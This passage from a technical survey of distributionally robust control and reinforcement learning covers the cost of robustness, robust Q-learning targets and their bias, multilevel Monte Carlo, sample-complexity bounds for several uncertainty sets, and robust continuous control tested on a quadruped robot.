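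The policy was tested on a simulated ring of 20 nodes in a power network, with frequency sensors at every second node. The single ball had radius 1.77, the square root of the sum of the squared radii in the older method, so it contained every combination of independent noise distributions that the older method allowed. When the added correlated noise was weak, the new controller performed slightly worse than the alternatives. Above a noise intensity of 0.15, it outperformed both LQG and the method with separate balls. The horizon was only two steps, which leaves little time for correlations to build up.

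### What robustness costs

Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, compare the robust linear controller with an oracle controller that knows the true noise distribution. If the ball contains that distribution, the robust controller's excess cost is at most a fraction

2ρ(2b + ρ)/c

of the oracle's cost, where b² is the largest eigenvalue of the estimated noise covariance and c is the smallest eigenvalue of the true one. With b = c = 1, the bound is 4% at radius 0.01, 42% at 0.1 and 600% at 1.

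To guarantee that the excess cost stays within a tolerance ε, the number of samples must grow like (1/ε)^d, where d is the dimension of the whole noise sequence. In a test on a five-step problem with two states, d was 14, so halving the tolerance would take about 16,000 times as much data. This requirement looks far too pessimistic, because the bound on the excess cost held in the test even with far fewer samples than the guarantee needs.

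With 50 or 100 samples, a small positive radius reduced the true cost, and larger radii raised it again. With more data, up to 50,000 samples, every increase in the radius raised the cost. At large radii the amount of data made almost no difference, because the radius alone determined how cautious the controller was.

### Worst single disturbances

Bounding the worst-case expectation limits only the average cost, but some constraints must hold every time, such as keeping a vehicle in its lane in any gust of wind. Engineers then assume that the disturbance w lies in a known set W and plan for the worst point in it. This is the most pessimistic case of distributional robustness, in which the adversary may choose any distribution on W. For a state 1 + w with w between −1 and 1, the worst squared value is 4, whereas the expected squared value is about 1.33 if w is uniform.

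Robust predictive control uses support functions in this way. A predictive controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first control and then plans again. Suppose the state must satisfy aᵀx ≤ b. The next state satisfies this for every w in W exactly when

aᵀ(Ax + Bu) ≤ b − σ_W(a)

The controller can therefore plan as if there were no disturbance, with the limit tightened by σ_W(a). If W is a norm ball of radius α, the tightening is exactly α‖a‖_*, because the entries of a disturbance need not sum to zero.

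Over several steps, disturbances accumulate while feedback shrinks the earlier ones. If feedback multiplies the gap between the actual and the planned state by a matrix M at each step, a disturbance from k steps ago contributes Mᵏw. Since aᵀMᵏw is the inner product of (Mᵏ)ᵀa and w, and support functions of sums add up, the tightening after n steps is

σ_W(a) + σ_W(Mᵀa) + … + σ_W((Mⁿ⁻¹)ᵀa)

Suppose a scalar state must stay below 3, disturbances are at most 0.2 in size, and feedback halves the gap between the actual and planned states at each step. The planned state must then stay below 2.8 after one step, 2.7 after two and 2.65 after three, and this limit never falls below 2.6. These limits don't depend on the current state, so the engineer can compute them once, before the system runs.

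## Learning a robust policy from data

In reinforcement learning, the program often has no table of transition probabilities. It has only a training system, such as a simulator, that returns a next state whenever the program tries an action. In this section, p̂ is the training system's transition distribution. The program can only sample from p̂, and it looks for a policy with a high worst-case value over a ball around p̂.

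The training data are sampled from p̂, not from the worst-case model. They are still enough to estimate the worst-case expected value, because the dual objective is an expectation under p̂ or a simple function of such expectations.

### A robust target for Q-learning

After observing a reward r and a next state s′, ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s,a) a small step towards r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the largest Q(s′,a′) over actions a′. For a total variation ball of radius ρ, the clipped dual from the section on norm balls changes this target to

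r + γ[ min(V(s′), α) − ρ(α − min V) ]

For a fixed threshold α, the average of the bracket over next states is the dual objective at α. Any α therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case by weak duality, and the best α gives the exact value. In the three-state example with ρ = 0.1, the best threshold is 10, which makes the bracket 9.2, 5.2 or 1.2, depending on the next state. Its average under p̂ is 6.4.

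Published versions of the formula differ by a factor of two. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines total variation as half the 1-norm and multiplies by ρ, as here. A 2024 paper on model-free learning by Wang and colleagues uses the same definition but multiplies by ρ/2, which is correct only if ρ is a radius in the 1-norm. Their formula would give 6.8 in the example.

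### Why the maximum causes bias

The best α depends on p̂, so the program has to find it from data. A plug-in estimate can be computed by drawing a batch of next states, computing their frequencies and maximising the dual objective for those frequencies. This estimate is too high on average. For each α the objective is linear in the frequencies, so its maximum over α is convex in them. By Jensen's inequality, the expected maximum is at least the maximum at the expected frequencies, which are p̂.

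With a batch of one, the three possible estimates in the example are 9.2, 5.6 and 2, and they average 6.68 instead of 6.4. Averaging more of these estimates does not help, because the average converges to 6.68. Batches of two average about 6.52. The problem is worse for a Kullback-Leibler ball, because the ball around a single sample contains only that sample, so the estimate is V(s′). Its average is the ordinary expectation, 7.2, whereas the true worst case at radius 0.05 is 6.19. The bias is always upward, so it makes uncertain actions look safer than they are, and repeated updates can multiply it by up to 1/(1 − γ).

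The bias comes from the maximum, so it does not arise for sets whose worst case is linear in p̂. Under contamination the target is r + γ[(1 − R)V(s′) + R·min V], so Wang and Zou could learn from one sample at a time. The closed form for norm balls is also linear in p̂. In the example it gives 9.2, 5.2 and 1.2, which have the correct average, but it is wrong wherever a non-negativity constraint binds at p̂.

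### Large batches

A program with a generative model, a simulator that it can start from any state and action, can make the bias small by using large batches. Shi and colleagues draw N next states for every state-action pair, build a model from the frequencies and run robust value iteration on it. Their theorems bound the bias and the random error together.

Such proofs must account for α being chosen from the data, because an estimate that is accurate for any one α fixed in advance may be inaccurate for the chosen α. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a finite grid of dual variables. For the chi-square dual, the error at any point exceeds the largest error on the grid by at most twice the grid spacing. This works well because the dual variable is a single number. A similarly fine grid over the distributions themselves would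 need a number of points exponential in the number of states.

The Kullback-Leibler dual needs more care because it divides by the multiplier λ. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) shows that if the best λ for the nominal distribution is positive, then with enough samples the best λ for the observed frequencies is above a fixed positive number with high probability. The number of samples required depends on the nominal distribution.

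### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Storing an estimated model takes up to S²A numbers for S states and A actions, while a Q-table takes only SA. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, that is a billion numbers against 100,000. Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias without storing a model. Let m_k be the average plug-in estimate from 2^k samples. As k grows, m_k approaches the true worst case, which therefore equals

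m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + …

The program estimates this infinite sum by computing one randomly chosen term. It picks level n with probability P_n, draws 2ⁿ⁺¹ samples and computes the plug-in estimate from all of them. It also computes one estimate from the odd-numbered samples and one from the even-numbered samples, subtracts the average of these two from the full estimate, and divides the difference by P_n. On average, the result equals the sum of all the terms after m₀.

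The expected number of samples is finite only if P_n falls faster than 2⁻ⁿ. The variance is finite only if P_n falls more slowly than the mean square of the differences. That mean square can fall only as fast as 2⁻ⁿ, in which case no P_n meets both conditions. The earlier methods kept the variance finite, so a single update needed infinitely many samples on average.

Wang and colleagues set P_n = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ and drop every correction above a threshold level. Each level up to the threshold then adds one sample on average. For a run of T updates, they set the threshold to 2 log₂ T, so a run of a million updates uses about 42 samples per update and state-action pair. Dropping the corrections leaves a bias that shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises.

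The method needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to learn the robust Q-values to within ε for total variation and chi-square balls. Kullback-Leibler balls multiply this by 1/p_min², where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model.

The sum also needs an estimate of m₀, for which Wang and colleagues use V(s′) from a single sample. This is correct for Kullback-Leibler and chi-square balls. For total variation, it is wrong if the dual takes min V over all states. In the example, m₀ is then 6.68 but the average of V(s′) is 7.2, so the method would converge to 6.92. Replacing V(s′) with the one-sample robust estimate, V(s′) − ρ(V(s′) − min V), corrects the error.

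### What robustness costs in samples

The usual measure of difficulty is the number of samples needed to find an ε-optimal policy, one whose worst-case value is within ε of the best in every state. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without robustness, H³SA/ε² samples from a generative model are necessary and sufficient, up to constants and logarithmic factors, which the bounds below also omit.

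Clavier and colleagues proved in 2023 that H⁴SA/ε² samples are enough for every p-norm ball of any radius, in both the (s,a)-rectangular and the s-rectangular case. For radii up to (1 − γ)/(2γS^(1/q)), they reduced H⁴ to H³, the rate for an ordinary MDP. At γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.005 for the 1-norm and about 0.0005 for the 2-norm with 100 states. They obtained the H³ rate by bounding the random error with the variance of the next state's value instead of its range.

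For total variation balls, Shi and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that match over almost the whole range of radii. The number of samples needed scales as H³ when the radius ρ is at most 1/H and as H²/ρ when it is larger, so it falls as the radius grows beyond 1/H. According to *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), Clavier and coauthors extended this rate to general p-norm balls in 2024.

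The table gives the number of samples that is known to be enough, divided by SA/ε².

| Uncertainty set | Radius ρ | Samples | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | H³ | 1 million |
| Total variation | above 1/H | H²/ρ | 100,000 at ρ = 0.1 |
| Chi-square | any | H⁴(1 + ρ) | 200 million at ρ = 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 1 to log(1/p_min) | H³/p_min + H⁴e^ρ | 370 million at ρ = 1, p_min = 0.01 |

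Total variation is easier because its adversary makes the states more alike. It can always send the system to the worst state with probability ρ. Let M and m be the largest and smallest robust values. Since a reward is at most 1,

M ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − ρ)M + ρm]

Subtracting m from both sides and rearranging gives M − m ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)). At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the values of any two states differ by at most 9.2, whereas without robustness they can differ by up to 100. The random error in an estimated expectation is proportional to how much the values vary, so the program needs fewer samples.

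Shi and colleagues conclude that learning a robust policy in this case takes almost no more samples than learning an ordinary one, but this depends on measuring the error ε in absolute terms. An error of 1 is 1% of the ordinary problem's range of 100 and about 11% of the robust problem's range of 9.2. If ε is instead a fixed percentage of the largest possible range, the robust problem at these settings needs roughly ten times as many samples as the ordinary one.

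### Why the shape of the ball matters

For chi-square balls with a radius near 1, Shi and colleagues proved that a sample size that scales as H⁴ is both necessary and sufficient, so learning takes H times as many samples as in an ordinary MDP. At very large radii, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the radius ρ. Away from radius 1, their upper and lower bounds differ by at most a power of H.

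The reason is that the adversaries multiply errors in the estimates of small probabilities by different factors. Suppose an action leads to a bad state with a small probability q and otherwise to a good one. A total variation adversary raises q to q + ρ, so an error in the estimate of q carries over unchanged. A chi-square adversary raises it to q + √(ρq(1 − q)), which is steep near q = 0, so a small error in q is magnified. The Kullback-Leibler worst case is even steeper there. The table lists the factor for each adversary.

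| Nominal probability q | Total variation | Chi-square, ρ = 1 | Kullback-Leibler, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 51 | 126 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 501 | about 4,700 |

With N samples, the typical error in the estimate of an event's probability q is about √(q/N), which shrinks as the event becomes rarer. Under the chi-square ball, the worst-case probability becomes more sensitive to q at a rate that cancels this, so its error is about √(ρ/N)/2 however small q is. Under the Kullback-Leibler ball, the error in the worst-case probability grows as q falls, so p_min appears in the bounds.

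### Kullback-Leibler bounds

Early sample-complexity bounds for Kullback-Leibler balls contained the factor e^(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. Later work removed this factor, and the best bound before 2026 was H⁴SA/(p_min ε²). That bound could not be tight for small balls, because at radius zero the problem is an ordinary MDP, for which the number of samples needed grows only as H³.

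The 2026 bounds of Wang and colleagues close this gap. For radii below both (1 − γ)² and p_min, their rate is the ordinary one. For radii up to 1, the factor over the ordinary rate is

min{ e^(2ρ/p_min), 1 + 2√ρ/p_min, 2/p_min } + √ρ/(1 − γ)

They also proved that for radii between 1 − γ and log(1/p_min) the factor must be at least the largest of 1, ρe^ρ/(1 − γ) and ρ²(1 − γ)/p_min. With γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.01 and the example's radius of 0.05, the robust problem therefore needs between five and several dozen times as many samples as the ordinary one. The two bounds match over several ranges of the radius, and the gap between them is largest when p_min is very small.

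When the radius is at least log(1/p_min), the worst-case expected value is the value of the worst reachable state, so the exact probabilities no longer matter. The data only have to include every possible next state at least once, and the sample requirement drops to SA/p_min, whatever ε is.

For the long-run average reward, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives optimal rates for total variation balls when a generative model is available. It leaves open the cases of other divergences and of learning without a generative model.

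### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the program has only records of past decisions and cannot collect more. Shi and colleagues show that if every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction μ_min of the data, their bounds hold with 1/μ_min in place of SA, the number of pairs. The two are equal when the records cover all pairs equally, but if the rarest of 100 pairs appears once in every 10,000 records, the amount of data required is a hundred times larger.

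Offline methods therefore often subtract a second penalty for state-action pairs with little data. *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for models that are linear in d known features. It uses the same shrinking of robust values as in the total variation case. When the radius is of constant order, the range of the values, and therefore their variance, stays bounded however long the episode lasts. Weighting the data by estimates of this variance tightens the error bound.

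### Learning by acting in the training system

An online learner begins each episode in a given state and sees only the states that its actions lead to, because it has no simulator that it can start in any state. The usual measure of its performance is the robust regret, the sum over episodes of the gap between the best worst-case value and the worst-case value of the policy it used in that episode.

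With total variation balls, some problems of this kind are impossible to learn. Suppose the training system always leads to a state with reward 2 and never to another state x, where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. An adversary with radius 0.1 sends the learner to x with probability 0.1, so the worst-case value is 1.9 with the right action in x and 1.8 with the wrong one. The learner has to guess which action is right, so it loses 0.05 per episode on average, however many episodes it plays. With a generative model, it could have tried both actions in x directly.

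*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls this difficulty support shift, and *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a lower bound on regret for the same problem with two players. Two assumptions remove it:

- There are fail-states, which give no reward and which the system never leaves, such as a robot that has fallen over.
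- The minimal value vanishes, meaning that the lowest robust value over all starting states is zero. This covers every problem with fail-states and some without them.

When min V is zero, the total variation dual becomes the maximum over α of E[min(V, α)] − ρα. This expression depends only on states that the training system reaches. The adversary in effect takes probability ρ away from the best outcomes and ends the episode with that probability instead.

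In an ordinary MDP, assuming that some state has value zero loses no generality, because the analyst can add an unreachable state with that value. When the uncertainty radius is positive, adding the state changes the problem, because the adversary can move probability to it. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that may fall and earn no further reward, but not for a shop that makes some sales whatever happens.

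Under the fail-state assumption, *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) bounds the regret after K episodes of H steps. With a single agent, the bound is on the order of √(min{1/ρ, H}·H²SAK). As with a generative model, once the radius exceeds 1/H, increasing it makes learning easier.

Every model in a chi-square or Kullback-Leibler ball reaches only states in the nominal support, so these balls need neither assumption. In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) proved that, up to logarithmic factors, H⁵(1 + ρ)SA/ε² samples are enough for chi-square balls and no method can use fewer.

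Their result for Kullback-Leibler balls is much weaker. The upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of e^(2H²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for episodes of only five steps. They also require the best multiplier λ to stay above a positive constant, although they describe their results as free of additional assumptions. This requirement excludes large radii, at which the best λ is zero.

### Optimism: the same ball with the opposite sign

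An online learner also has to decide which actions to try. A standard rule is to act as if the best plausible model were true. UCRL2 (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) puts a 1-norm ball around the observed next-state frequencies for each state-action pair and plans with the most favourable model in it. The inner problem becomes a maximum, σ_U(v), and the norm-ball penalty βκ_∞(v) becomes a bonus, which is 0.8 in the example.

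Neu and Pike-Burke (2020) used convex duality to show that planning with the best model in such a set is equivalent to ordinary value iteration with a bonus added to the rewards. An algorithm can therefore explore optimistically without computing that model.

The optimistic ball represents what the learner does not yet know. Its radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n visits, so four times as many visits reduce the example's bonus from 0.8 to 0.4. If the bonus makes a poor action look good, the learner tries the action and discovers that it is poor. The robust ball represents how far the real system may differ from the training system, so more training data does not shrink it. Ghosh and colleagues use both in an algorithm that estimates the worst case over the robust ball and adds a bonus for the sampling error in that estimate.

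### Continuous control

On continuous state spaces, the program must represent the value function with a neural network or another parametric form. Li and colleagues point out that fitting such a function directly to the robust Bellman equation is a non-convex problem, even with linear features, because the equation contains a minimum. Repeated updates can diverge, for the reason given in the section on Wasserstein balls.

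Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, avoid a ball of distributions. They describe the transition model by a few parameters w, such as friction or the mean of the next state, and let the adversary change w by at most α in the 2-norm. A first-order expansion of the model p(s′|s,a;w) around the nominal parameters makes the problem linear in the change, and the conjugate of the uncertainty set then gives the penalty

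α ∫ ‖∇_w p(s′|s,a;w) V(s′)‖₂ ds′

For each observed transition, the program estimates the integral using a few samples from a Gaussian distribution centred on the next state. It then subtracts the penalty from the target of an existing algorithm, soft actor-critic.

The norm is inside the integral, as if the adversary could choose a different parameter change for every next state. If the adversary must choose one change for all next states, the linearised problem has the norm outside the integral, which gives a smaller penalty. The difference matters when values are large. Suppose V is 100 everywhere, the next state is a single number with standard deviation 1, and α = 0.01. Then no change in w affects the expected value, but the penalty is about 0.8. The ball-alone formula for norm balls has the same flaw.

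Zhang and colleagues also replace the fixed ball with a set that adapts to the value function V. The program computes how strongly each parameter affects V at the current state and lets the sensitive parameters vary more. In a test where a particle moves towards a target under friction, the set becomes an ellipse that is longer in the direction where the particle moves faster.

Policies were trained on six simulated tasks from a benchmark for real-world reinforcement learning, then tested with one physical parameter changed at a time, such as the mass of a pole or the friction of the ground. The score was the average return over the range of changes. The table gives the average rank of each of the six methods over four parameters per task.

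| Task | No regularisation | Fixed 2-norm set | Adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 4.5 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Two-legged standing | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| Four-legged walking | 5.25 | 4.25 | 1.25 |

The gains were uneven. Under changes in ground friction, the four-legged walker scored 970 with the adaptive set and 684 without regularisation. Under changes in joint damping, the standing task scored 515 with the adaptive set and 607 without regularisation, although the spread was over 100 for both. An ordinary penalty on the size of the network's weights, which is unrelated to uncertain transitions, made results worse on the two simpler tasks but was competitive on the hardest one.

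Zhang and colleagues then transferred policies from a simulator to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, and ran 50 trials per method. The robust policy stood up as well as it had in simulation, while the policy from standard training failed to stand. In walking, the standard policy hardly moved the robot's legs. The robust policy bent and moved all four legs but performed much worse than in simulation. It was trained on only one simulator setting, whereas domain randomisation, the usual method for such transfers, trains on many random settings.

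The penalty is practical to compute in these tasks because the state has at most a few dozen positions and velocities. It requires a gradient with respect to every uncertain parameter, so Zhang and colleagues expect the computational burden to become critical for learned transition models with millions of parameters. They suggest that a program would first have to detect which parameters matter.
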